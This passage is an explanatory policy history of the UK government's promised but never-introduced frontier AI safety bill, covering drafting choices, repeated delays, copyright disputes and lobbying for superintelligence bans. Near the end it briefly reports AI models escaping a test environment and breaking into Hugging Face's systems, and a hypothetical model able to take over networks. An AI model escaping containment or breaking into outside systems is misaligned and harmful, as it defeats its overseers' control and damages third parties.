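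Kyle, by then technology secretary, was more definite nine days later. In a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), he referred to "legislative proposals" and promised to consult on them shortly. He said they would be "highly targeted", apply to a small number of developers, create no new rules for people who use AI, and focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". The last point probably meant a threshold above any model then on sale, so the law might not have affected any company when it took effect.

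### What the bill would probably have contained

The government never published the bill's text, so its contents have to be pieced together from briefings and speeches. That summer, people briefed on the discussions told the Financial Times that Kyle had reassured technology companies about the bill. The bill would make their existing voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into a separate government body, according to TipRanks' *UK's AI bill will be narrowly focused on most advanced models*. Computing reported that he had promised not to let it become a "Christmas tree bill", to which MPs and departments add many other measures.

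Kyle confirmed both aims at a Financial Times conference on 6 November. He called the voluntary agreement on testing "a good code" that the bill would make legally binding, according to an extract from the newspaper's report in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. The institute, then a directorate of DSIT, would become an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. This would give it "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens". The extract said MPs would see the bill in the current parliament, which could last until 2029. Tech Monitor reported that it would come in the current session, a much earlier deadline.

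| Part of the bill | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements on testing become binding | Briefings in summer 2024; Kyle in public, November 2024 | Confirmed aim |
| Institute becomes an arm's-length body | Briefings in summer 2024; Kyle in public, November 2024 | Confirmed aim |
| Institute has a statutory footing | Kyle, June 2024; a minister's written answer, October 2024 | Confirmed aim, but its powers are unknown |
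| Rules cover only a few developers, and no users | Kyle's written statement, July 2024 | Confirmed aim |
| Companies share safety test data | Kyle, February and June 2024 | Promised in opposition |
| Companies give notice before training; independent oversight of tests | Kyle, November 2023 and February 2024 | Promised in opposition |
| Companies submit models to the institute for testing | Would follow if the testing agreement became a duty to give access | Inferred |
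| Thresholds, penalties, power to stop a release | None | Unknown |

A duty to submit models would have mattered most to the institute, but it is also the hardest part to reconcile with what Kyle said next. *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024) reports that in December he told a parliamentary committee that developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing once their code became law. Under the voluntary promises, the institute still needed the companies' permission to get any model, so ministers could have guaranteed it access only by demanding more than the companies had signed up to.

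A law that copied the commitments would still have been useful, because it would have covered new companies, stopped companies from quietly withdrawing, and allowed a court to penalise a company that broke its word. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* mentions persistent rumours that Sunak's government had been working on legislation to make the voluntary commitments mandatory. If the rumours were true, Kyle may have inherited much of his bill from the department.

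### The choices a drafter would have faced

A bill with these aims would have left most of the difficult decisions still to make. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* discusses many of them. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, published it in September 2024, while officials were working on the bill. The paper's six authors included Nitarshan Rajkumar, the government's first frontier AI researcher. Its contributors included staff of Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, though the editors noted that contributing did not imply agreement.

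In opposition Kyle wanted companies to give notice before training a model above a certain capability, but nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. A bill would therefore need a threshold based on something a company knows in advance. The usual choice is computing power, because developers have to plan for it. The EU imposes extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and Biden's executive order used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. A Californian bill of 2024 used a training cost of $100 million. Annual revenue would be easy to check, but it would miss well-funded start-ups with few sales and catch large firms that build no models of their own.

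Each of these measures goes out of date quickly. Training costs may fall, and someone could build a small model for harmful purposes. Newer "reasoning" models also improve their answers by using more computing power when they respond to a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. Ritchie and colleagues suggest a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the largest so far. They cite an estimate that the computing power behind the most capable models was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a record-breaking model would drop out of the law's scope after about 20 months, whereas a fixed threshold would cover more companies every year. The Tony Blair Institute expected that the law would need a combination of measures that officials could update, and advised against putting any number in the Act.

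A drafter would have to decide what triggers a test. Release is the easiest moment to define, but a rule based on it would miss models that a company uses only internally, and could miss those it shares with chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Requiring notice before training would give testers months to prepare, though they would have nothing to test yet. The drafter would also have to decide how large an update counts as a new model. The Tony Blair Institute also wanted monitoring and incident reports after release, because many risks depend on who uses a model and for what.

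Kyle spoke about sharing data and making commitments binding, but the available reports do not cover what would happen if a test went badly. Parliament could require the company to fix the problem, let a regulator delay the release, or merely make sure that ministers knew. Companies promised at Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks exceeded their own thresholds. Making that promise law would penalise a company that released a model exceeding its own strict threshold, but not a rival that had set a lax one. A common minimum would fix this but would be stricter than the voluntary code.

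**Penalties.** The Tony Blair Institute considered fines, criminal penalties, delays to a model's wide release, and the loss of government contracts or of access to British resources such as UK Biobank, a large collection of health data. It doubted that fines would change companies' behaviour much, but still wanted enforcement powers in the bill to signal that compliance mattered and to build the case for stronger rules later.

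**Companies based abroad.** Parliament can penalise a foreign company's British subsidiary, but it cannot practically stop a training run in Texas. The Tony Blair Institute argued that measures which only delay a model in Britain "do little to improve AI safety" because most development happens elsewhere. It also warned that if Britain demanded very deep access, other governments might do the same, making the companies' secrets harder to protect.

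### One American release, with and without the bill

A hypothetical Californian company, Northgate, has trained a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and plans to release it worldwide in six weeks. In the company's own tests, the model sometimes takes over a small company's network without help. Northgate has signed the Seoul commitments, and under its safety framework it will not release a model that can do this reliably. It decides that its model is not reliable enough at this for the framework to prevent the release.

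Without the bill, Northgate can choose whether to invite the institute to test the model before release. If it does, the testers may find that the safeguards fail within a few hours and that the attack succeeds more often than Northgate thought. They tell the company and warn ministers, and Northgate fixes what it can before releasing the model on the planned date. If Northgate does not invite them, the testers first use the model on the same day as everybody else, and ministers know only what the company publishes.

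If Parliament passed a bill containing everything Kyle promised, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a duty to submit models, Northgate would have to tell the government about the model before training it, send in its hacking results, and give the institute access in time for a proper test. Refusing would be an offence. To be useful, the Act or its regulations would have to specify how much time the institute gets and whether its testers get a version with the safeguards off. The institute would make the same discovery as before, but ministers would be certain to hear of it before the release, and the National Cyber Security Centre could start warning likely targets.

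Northgate might still release the model on time. If the law is no stricter than the code, the company's own framework remains the legal standard, and Northgate can argue that its reading of "reliably" was reasonable. A court could disagree, but probably not within six weeks. In this case the bill would have given the government much better information but little control.

Suppose the Act also let a regulator block the British launch. Northgate could still release the model everywhere else, and a criminal abroad could use it against a British hospital the next day while British customers waited. The block would protect the hospital only if Northgate decided to fix the model for everyone, perhaps because maintaining two versions was expensive or other regulators were asking similar questions. Northgate could instead decide the British market was not worth the trouble. A block would work better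 against harms that happen where people use the model, such as a chatbot giving British users dangerous advice.

### A cautious first bill or a new regulator

The Tony Blair Institute and Ritchie and colleagues both wanted Parliament to pass legislation covering a few large developers, but they disagreed about how much to do at once. The Tony Blair Institute thought the models of 2024 posed limited risks, so restrictive rules were not yet justified. But companies were spending billions on models whose abilities nobody could predict, so it wanted the first law to help the government learn. The law would require well-resourced developers to manage risks and report on them, exempt smaller ones, and leave the technical details to departments and expert bodies. The paper cited the Automated Vehicles Bill as a model, which had clear aims but gave officials room in how they carried them out.

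Its case for a narrow bill also depended on a wider plan, with much more money for existing regulators and a timetable for filling other gaps, such as educational technology, which has no regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly welcomed the plan in the King's Speech as only a first step, according to Tech Monitor.

The think tank also recommended that Britain not repeat tests done in another country that had signed both the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, so that companies would not have to submit the same model to several governments. The United States qualified, but China did not because it had signed only the Bletchley declaration. Under such a clause, a company could have satisfied British law in September 2026 with American test results, even while the American government was asking it to keep the model from British testers. To prevent this, the Act would have had to give the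 institute a right to see the results, and probably a right to run its own tests if it was not satisfied with them.

Ritchie and colleagues, writing in July 2025 about more capable models, wanted a regulator with powers of enforcement. It would be "principles-based", meaning that the law would set the outcome and each company would choose how to achieve it. They proposed three duties:

- safety: a company must not impose intolerable risks on society by developing or deploying a system;
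- cybersecurity: it must prevent the theft of its models;
- transparency: it must give relevant information to regulators, users and the firms that build on its models.

A more prescriptive law might tell a company how to encrypt its model's weights, and be out of date within a year. The principle would require the company to prevent theft by whatever means currently work, and to convince the regulator that it had done so. The regulator would then have the difficult job of deciding what counts as "intolerable" while knowing less about the system than its developers, which is why Ritchie and colleagues insisted on a regulator with significant expertise.

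They argue for regulating developers as well as users partly because a developer can change the training data or teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and its customers can't. They point out that other industries have rules at every stage. An aircraft manufacturer must build to certain standards, the airline must maintain the plane, and the pilot must fly it competently. They also draw a more speculative comparison with large banks, because a fault in one widely used model could affect thousands of businesses at once.

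### Keeping the tester apart from the regulator

Both proposals would have kept the institute from becoming the regulator. The argument is that companies are more open with testers who cannot punish them, and that the institute needs this openness to develop better tests. The Tony Blair Institute compared the AI institute to the National Physical Laboratory, which is respected for its technical work and does not enforce rules. It also cited the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data while a separate regulator holds the powers. Ritchie and colleagues added that the Trump administration might see foreign regulation of American models as overreach, which would make cooperation with a regulator even harder.

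The two proposals differ on where the institute should sit. The think tank, like Kyle, wanted it at arm's length from ministers. It warned that the government had once planned to make the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independent but never did, which weakened the centre. Ritchie and colleagues preferred to keep the institute within government as a source of expertise, like the National Cyber Security Centre.

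The separation would also be incomplete. The Tony Blair Institute wanted the institute to monitor and publicly report on whether companies complied, and until a regulator existed, ministers would impose penalties based on its evidence. Companies would soon realise that anything they showed the testers could reach a minister with the power to fine them. Separation would still have some value, because someone other than the tester would weigh the evidence and hear the company's side, but it would not preserve the informal trust that both proposals were meant to protect. It would also require two sets of experts in a field where the government already struggled to recruit one.

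### Cost, timing and investment

The objection about cost is weakest for the companies the bill was aimed at, since they already ran safety tests and had published frameworks. Their main burden would probably be delay, if a test took weeks while a competitor was releasing its own model. Eleanor Lightbody, chief executive of the legal AI company Luminance, warned in July 2024 that a "one-size-fits-all approach" would be rigid and quickly go out of date. The bill's narrow scope addresses the first part of her complaint, and letting officials set the details would address the second. But a company could then not tell from the Act alone what it had to do, even though Kyle had promised that the law would end "regulatory uncertainty".

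The worry that standards were not ready was better founded. The Tony Blair Institute feared that a rushed law would lock in the wrong requirements and damage the AI Safety Institute's relationship with developers. It still thought early 2025 was an ideal time to introduce a bill, after the American election and before the EU finished its code of practice for general-purpose models. Ritchie and colleagues argued against waiting for mature standards. They expected models to improve at least as much before a bill passed as they had between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3.

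The most serious objection concerned investment. The EU's market is large enough that a company may apply European rules everywhere rather than make two versions of a product, but Britain's is much smaller. Ritchie and colleagues accepted that companies might leave Britain rather than meet requirements they did not already follow, so they wanted British rules to stay close to the Seoul commitments and the EU's requirements. They also argued that most of the economic benefit of AI goes to the people and firms that use it, so growth depends more on adoption than on light rules for developers.

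A law close to existing practice is less likely to drive companies away, but it would have changed little at first. It would have started to matter when a company found one of its promises expensive to keep. Of the leading developers, Google DeepMind would have been the most exposed, as the only one based in Britain.

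## How the bill was put off between July 2024 and July 2026

In a written statement on 26 July 2024, Peter Kyle promised to consult shortly on a law that would, among other things, give the institute "a permanent remit to enhance the safety of AI over the longer term", according to the UK Parliament website. Ministers repeated the commitment to legislate several times over the next two years but never opened the consultation.

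Ministers also gave deadlines early on. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that in November 2024 Kyle pledged to legislate within the next year, though other reports of the same appearance put the deadline at the end of the session or of the parliament. People in Westminster expected a draft by the end of 2024. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer with his own private member's bill on AI, recalled in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* that "nothing appeared".

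In January 2025 the government renewed its promise of a frontier AI bill in its reply to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a strategy for expanding the British AI industry. Six weeks later ministers delayed the bill until at least the summer, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, which cited Labour sources who had spoken to the Guardian. In June the Guardian reported that Kyle had dropped the short bill in favour of a "comprehensive" one, covering copyright as well as safety, which would have to wait for the next session of Parliament.

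Liz Kendall replaced Kyle that September. In *The stakes are too high* (PoliticsHome, 2025), the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney urged her to revive the bill. Olney had asked Kyle's department when it would consult on frontier AI, and had received a general statement about supporting regulators, with no date. The promise of a consultation had already become vaguer by March 2025, when DSIT was offering one "in due course". The government had earlier told the Commons technology committee that it would consult "shortly", according to Radmore in *Government responds on governance of AI*.

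The next session of Parliament opened on 13 May 2026. UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), the full text of the speech, contains no AI bill and does not mention AI.

| Date | Promise or postponement | Reason ministers gave | Reason others gave | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2024 | King's Speech promises to "seek to establish" legislation, but names no bill | None | Ministers had been in office for less than two weeks | King's Speech 2024; Deniston and colleagues |
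| 26 July 2024 | Kyle promises to consult "shortly" | – | – | UK Parliament; PoliticsHome |
| 6 November 2024 | Kyle pledges to legislate within a year | – | – | Jackson |
| Christmas 2024 | No draft appears | None | Ministers feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies | Computing; Computer Weekly |
| 13 January 2025 | Government promises again to consult, and to make the institute a statutory body | – | – | Reply to the Action Plan |
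| February 2025 | Bill put back to the summer at the earliest | DSIT was still refining its proposals | Fear of a backlash from the Trump administration | Computing; Jackson |
| June 2025 | "Comprehensive" bill replaces the short one and moves to the next session | – | Ministers wanted to settle safety and copyright in one law | The Guardian |
| September 2025 | Kendall takes over; still no consultation | – | – | PoliticsHome |
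| December 2025 | Still no bill | Existing regulators already covered AI | "Competing priorities"; American pressure | City AM; LabourList |
| 13 May 2026 | King's Speech contains no AI bill | None in the speech | The government preferred to "wait and see" | UK Government; Computer Weekly |
| By July 2026 | Renewed work on compulsory testing lapses | – | – | The Guardian, September 2026 |

### The proposals ministers never settled

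Labour sources gave the Guardian two different accounts of the bill in February 2025. A senior source admitted that there were still "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like". Another suggested that officials had prepared a bill before Christmas and that ministers were reluctant to introduce it because it might make Britain a less attractive place to do AI research.

Both accounts could be true. Officials can draft clauses before ministers have agreed on them, and some of Kyle's aims, such as making the institute an arm's-length body, would have been fairly easy to put into legal language. The thresholds, the penalties and the power to stop a release were much harder, and Kyle had never said publicly what he wanted on any of these.

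DSIT showed it could consult on AI in December 2024, when it opened a consultation on copyright that set out four options and named a preferred one. More than 11,500 people and organisations responded. A consultation on frontier AI would have needed a similar document, committing ministers in writing to at least a range of answers. Ministers could have skipped the consultation, but they kept it as the next step and did not hold one.

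Unsettled proposals best explain the delay up to Christmas 2024, when most of the other causes had not yet taken effect. Joe Biden was still president, the copyright consultation opened only in December, and Kyle was in post throughout. It was also sensible to wait for the result of the American election, as the Tony Blair Institute had suggested. Unsettled proposals explain the later delay less well. By the spring of 2025 DSIT had had most of a year to settle them and at least one detailed outside design to work from. If the proposals were still vague, the most likely reason is that ministers did not want to decide.

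### Fear of Washington

Kyle made his November pledge the day after Americans elected Donald Trump. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on the day he took office in January, and that month he complained to the World Economic Forum that European fines on American technology companies were "a form of taxation". In Paris in February his vice president, JD Vance, criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" and called for rules that would not "strangle" the technology. Two weeks later Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers would hold the bill back until at least the summer to please the new administration.

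The bill was awkward to introduce at the time. Nearly all the companies it would have covered were American, so Washington would have seen a British duty to submit models for testing as another European attempt to regulate American firms. Britain was trying to avoid American tariffs, and the institute needed American goodwill to keep testing models. The institute already had some access without a law, so waiting must also have seemed to do little harm.

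The Commons technology committee, chaired by Labour's Chi Onwurah, asked Lord Vallance, the science minister, whether the lack of a bill was a response to Vance and Elon Musk's criticism of Europe's approach. DSIT's public answer, as Jackson reported it, avoided the question. It said the department was "continuing to refine our proposals" so that they would encourage innovation and investment.

The evidence that concern about Washington's reaction delayed the bill comes from anonymous sources. It is still better than an inference from dates, because the sources were describing their own party's unflattering reasons. They did not describe an American demand, and ministers may simply have guessed how Washington would react. The written record also fits their account. On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, the government was still promising to consult and to put the institute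 into law. The main change between then and late February was in America.

Fear of Washington is a weaker explanation for the bill's omission from the 2026 King's Speech. By that May the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting new models, so a British testing law would no longer have contradicted American policy in principle. American officials could still have objected to a foreign government testing American models first, as they had in September. But ministers who believed in the bill would have had a better argument to make to Washington in 2026 than in 2025.

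### Growth and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

In his July 2024 statement, Kyle promised the frontier AI law and announced that Matt Clifford would write a plan for using AI to help the economy. Kyle cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI might eventually add up to 1.5% a year to productivity. Clifford was by then chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science.

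The Action Plan, published on 13 January 2025, called for more computing power, data and skilled people, and for a home-grown industry with "serious players at multiple layers of the 'AI stack'" (the chain from chips and data centres up to finished products). Clifford counted the institute and a "proportionate, flexible regulatory approach" among the conditions needed to make the plan's ambition credible.

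In his foreword to the government's reply, published the same day, Keir Starmer called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". Heywood (2025), in *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities*, a commentary for the law firm Taylor Wessing, judged that the reply played down risk. That is fair as a description of its tone. But the reply also contained three promises that mattered to the institute, as SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* summarises them:

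- DSIT would confirm the institute's funding in the coming Spending Reviews;
- DSIT would consult on legislation to give companies regulatory certainty;
- the government intended to establish the institute as a statutory body.

The government kept the promise about money that June, and has not kept the other two.

The growth strategy nominally included the bill. Kyle had argued since July 2024 that the law would help growth by "ending regulatory uncertainty". This argument was not strong, because a company that faces no law has little regulatory uncertainty, and promising a bill without publishing its text probably created more uncertainty than it removed. When the bill became inconvenient, Kyle had no good answer to investors who preferred to do without it, because he had justified it by its benefits to them.

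The fear of losing investment had some basis. Computing pointed out that Britain has some of the world's highest electricity prices, which make data centres more expensive to run there than in the United States. Ministers had tried to compensate by designating data centres as critical national infrastructure and by creating AI Growth Zones, where companies could build them faster. Because the government could not offer cheap power, it may well have wanted to offer light regulation, particularly as the companies that train the models often build the data centres too.

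Some figures made the bill's economic risk look larger than it was. A Microsoft report estimated that a five-year delay in rolling out AI would cost more than £150 billion. Microsoft has an obvious interest, and its estimate concerns how quickly British firms adopt AI, whereas a law requiring a handful of developers to submit models for testing might have delayed a release by weeks.

Gina Neff, professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the New Statesman in *Does the UK need an AI Act?* (2025) that Starmer's government had borrowed Silicon Valley's habit of "positioning AI regulation as the opposite of innovation". The magazine wrote that Starmer and Kyle seemed to be copying the American approach.

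The programme announced in May 2026 is strong evidence for Neff's view. Its main measure on AI was part of the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let regulators run "sandboxes" across the economy, relaxing some rules for a time so that firms can test a new product under supervision. The government said in its briefing notes, quoted in Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), that AI sandboxes would help where existing rules "currently slow innovation". Labour took office promising new obligations for AI developers, and two years later it was preparing a bill to loosen the rules for businesses that use AI.

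The growth agenda was there from the beginning, including when Kyle was confidently promising a bill, so it alone cannot explain why ministers stopped when they did. It does explain why they were so easily put off. Once Trump's election had given them a stronger reason to delay, few people in a government that talked about AI mainly as a source of growth had a reason to push for the bill.

### Copyright and the "comprehensive" bill

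Under British copyright law, a developer who trains a model in Britain must use its own material or obtain a licence, as the lawyer John Buyers explained in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Otherwise, the owners may sue. AI companies wanted a wider exception to copyright. Musicians, writers and publishers wanted to be paid, or at least to be told what the companies had copied.

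In its December 2024 consultation the government preferred to let companies train AI on any copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. Only 3% of respondents supported this, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). The Daily Mail and the creative industries campaigned against it. The House of Lords tried to amend an unrelated data bill to make AI companies disclose the works they used. Ministers defeated the amendments in mid-2025, but to get the bill through they agreed to publish a report and an assessment of the options within nine months, according to Mondaq's *Unfinished Works*.

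The Guardian reported the plan for a "comprehensive" bill in June 2025, while peers were holding up the data bill over copyright. Covering both AI and copyright in one bill appealed to Kyle because he could tell peers that copyright would get its own debate and ask them to let the data bill through. But it tied an AI proposal with few committed opponents in Britain to a copyright proposal that almost nobody could agree on. Kyle had promised companies that the AI bill would not be a "Christmas tree bill", loaded with extra measures, yet he now planned to add copyright to it.

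Nine months later the plan had failed. On 18 March 2026 Kendall published the promised report and told MPs that the government "no longer has a preferred option" and would not change the law until it was confident that the reforms would work (UK Parliament, *Copyright and AI Progress*, 2026). People close to Kyle had signalled as early as May 2025, about ten months before this formal statement, that the opt-out was only one of several possibilities.

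A court case had meanwhile shown that British copyright law might not apply to AI training done abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, for copying its photographs to train it. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain, and it dropped that part of its claim.

The copyright dispute explains well the delay from June 2025 to March 2026, when the frontier AI rules had to wait for a settlement that was never reached. It also gave ministers a reason to avoid any AI bill, however narrow, because peers who had tried to add copyright clauses to a data bill would surely have tried again with an AI bill. This is an inference from the peers' behaviour in 2025, but any minister would have made it. Copyright does not excuse the short bill's absence from the King's Speech, because ministers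 had two months to return to it after copyright reform was put on hold.

### Kendall and the King's Speech of 2026

Kyle had already delayed the frontier AI bill before Kendall replaced him. In his 14 months in the post, he missed his own deadline for a consultation, put the bill back twice and merged it with copyright. New ministers often drop a predecessor's projects, and Kendall never gave the bill the public attention that Kyle had, but her appointment can explain at most why nobody picked it up again.

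She focused on harms that people were already reporting. In December 2025 she was "especially worried" about teenagers using chatbots and ordered a review of gaps in the Online Safety Act, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. That month DSIT insisted that AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep pace with the technology. In March its defence had been that it was still refining its proposals. The December position was close to the Conservative policy that Labour had promised to replace.

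Ministers could still legislate on AI when they wanted to. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, made it an offence to make or supply tools for generating child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images of adults. Creating a fake intimate image of an adult was already a crime. The act also let ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI chatbots, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Labour had now kept one of the two promises in its manifesto's sentence on AI, the one about deepfakes. The deepfake measures protected identifiable victims and had no opponents in Washington.

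The effect of pressure on parliamentary time is harder to assess. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour supporter of a ban on machines smarter than humans blamed "competing priorities" for the bill's slow progress. The writer wanted the bill and had no obvious reason to protect ministers, but the phrase could refer to many things besides parliamentary time.

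The session that began in July 2024 lasted more than 21 months, until 29 April 2026, which was long enough for a short bill. Full Fact's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) lists several other promises that the government did not meet in that time, including an energy independence law and a draft bill to ban conversion practices. Both reappeared in the King's Speech two weeks after the session ended, but the AI bill did not. Ministers chose 37 bills for the new session and left out frontier AI, so a crowded timetable is a poor explanation for the omission.

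Starmer's weakness may better explain why the 2026 King's Speech contained no AI bill, though the government had probably made that decision before his leadership crisis. After heavy election losses, many Labour MPs were trying to remove him, and Buckingham Palace had privately asked Downing Street whether the state opening should go ahead, according to The Week's *What's in the King's Speech?* (2026). He had little to gain from a quarrel with American technology companies. But Holmes had predicted in March, two months before the crisis reached the Palace, that the speech would contain nothing specific on AI. The programme also included other contentious measures, such as restrictions on jury trials. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, noted that Labour had "repeatedly committed" to AI legislation but that the government had instead spread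 its digital policies across many other bills.

### The work that lapsed

Ministers apparently returned to the idea after the King's Speech. The Guardian reported in September 2026 that they had resumed work on compulsory testing before release during Starmer's last months in office, but that the work then lapsed. This is one newspaper's account, published after most of those involved had left their posts. It is plausible, though, because the institute's test of Mythos Preview that April had given ministers their most concrete reason yet to want a right to see new models.

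If the account is accurate, it weakens the idea that Labour had abandoned the policy. Ministers can develop a proposal, and even introduce a bill, that the King's Speech did not mention. But a new government can easily drop work that exists only inside a department.

Kendall left the government on the day Burnham became prime minister (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*), and Burnham sacked Kyle, by then business secretary, in the same reshuffle. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government think tank, gave a mixed verdict on the newly abolished DSIT, listing "perpetual restructuring" and "slow progress in key policy areas" among its problems (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Burnham's stated priorities were the cost of living, devolution and social care, while Starmer had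 hoped AI would provide much of the growth he had promised.

A change of ministers explains this postponement better than it explains the others, but not fully, because Kanishka Narayan, the minister who had worked most directly on the subject under Starmer, now attended the Cabinet.

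## Pressure for a law since 2025 and the Burnham government's response

While ministers delayed the frontier AI bill, its supporters lobbied MPs and peers directly. The most persistent was ControlAI, a London non-profit that wants governments to stop companies from building AI that people cannot control. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, complained in 2023 that effective altruists were too close to the AI companies.

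### ControlAI's briefings

From late 2024 ControlAI's staff emailed parliamentarians, most of whom had never worked on AI, and offered each a private briefing on the risk of human extinction. Staff then asked them to support a public statement calling on ministers to deliver the binding rules that Labour had promised. By May 2025 ControlAI had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians. In December the Guardian reported that more than 100 had backed the campaign, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

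The statement was easy to sign because it held Labour to its own manifesto. In ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a briefing paper for parliamentarians from early 2025, the campaigners went much further. They wanted to turn the institute into a regulator that would issue three kinds of licence:

- a training licence, for developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations;
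- a compute licence, for data centres and cloud providers that can run more than 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, which would also have to check who their customers were;
- an application licence, for firms building on a licensed model, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the firm had made the model significantly more capable.

About a hundred of the Nvidia chips that AI companies were buying in 2023 would be enough to require a compute licence, so many universities and ordinary firms would need one. A data centre of that size would have to run continuously for more than three years to train one model at the first threshold. The low licence threshold might still be useful, because a developer could otherwise avoid the rules by splitting a training run across several smaller sites.

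ControlAI also wanted to ban four things regardless of a model's size: building AI that surpassed human intelligence in general tasks, building a system whose developer could not make a sound case that it was safe, letting a system escape its designated environment, and using AI to improve or develop other AI. The last ban would have seemed largely precautionary when ControlAI proposed it, but by late 2026 it would have outlawed normal practice at the leading companies, which were using their models to help build the next ones.

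The campaigners pointed out that ministers had already promised to make the institute a statutory body. But a statutory body can be purely advisory, and Peter Kyle had never offered the institute licensing powers.

ControlAI also paid for a YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults in January 2025, and Time published the results. The survey found that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% supported a ban on AI "smarter than humans". The first figure probably overstates support for a real bill, because people rarely object to a safety test when a pollster doesn't mention its drawbacks. The poll is still decent evidence that ministers were not delaying out of fear of voters, but it doesn't show that many people would have changed their vote over the issue, which is what would have worried ministers.

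### Two private member's bills

Lord Holmes introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023, well before this campaign. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the election. He introduced it again in March 2025, and it lapsed when the session ended in April 2026. The bill would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. It would also have required businesses using AI to appoint a responsible officer, and anyone training a model to declare the copyrighted material they used. The bill dealt with AI throughout the economy, so it would not have given the institute access to frontier models.

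The second bill followed security breaches by AI models and warnings from researchers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then found similar breaches by its own models. In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everybody within a decade at more than 10%, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles.

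That month the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. According to a second article on Mondaq (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities".

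The drafters defined superintelligence by what a system could do to the people in charge, without mentioning intelligence. This avoids an argument about how to measure intelligence, and it describes the danger that the campaigners fear. But a developer may not know that a model has this ability until the model exists, and by then a ban on developing it has failed. The word "circumvent" could also be read broadly. A model that helps criminals hide from the police circumvents human authorities, and a court would have to decide how much of this amounts to serious damage to national security.

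The bill would address the first problem by giving ministers the power to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could materially contribute to superintelligence. Most of the bill's practical effect would depend on what ministers counted as a precursor. If they included only the very largest training runs, the bill would affect a few companies. If they included today's frontier models, or the chips used to train them, it would give the government control over much of an existing industry in order to prevent a system that nobody has built. The bill also calls on Britain to lead an international coalition for a worldwide prohibition.

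Labour's 2024 plan assumed that companies would keep building stronger models and that the state should see them in time, whereas Sobel's bill assumes that some should not be built at all. More than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in twenty of the two Houses' members, asked Andy Burnham to support the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach but said it was exploring future interventions, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a summary of a Guardian report of 11 September.

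The Commons scheduled the second reading for Friday 13 November. MPs debate private members' bills on only a few Fridays a session. They seldom reach a bill low on the day's list, and a single MP can block an unreached bill by objecting. Mondaq expected Sobel's bill to make little further progress without the government's support. Two weeks after that date, Downing Street set out its policy on AI safety without mentioning the bill.

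Some of the pressure came from outside the campaign. Darren Jones, a former senior minister under Keir Starmer, wrote an open letter to Burnham and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, urging the United Nations to step in. In the Lords, peers complained that Starmer's government had never produced the comprehensive AI law it had promised. In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation, including testing and auditing, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Amodei may well have preferred rules he had helped to shape, but his essay made it harder for ministers to argue that a law would drive away the companies it covered.

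### What the two committees asked for

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. It wanted obligations that increased with a system's risk, stronger independent oversight and more transparency. This was much broader than Labour's manifesto promise, since it would have covered public bodies and ordinary businesses that use AI as well as a handful of developers.

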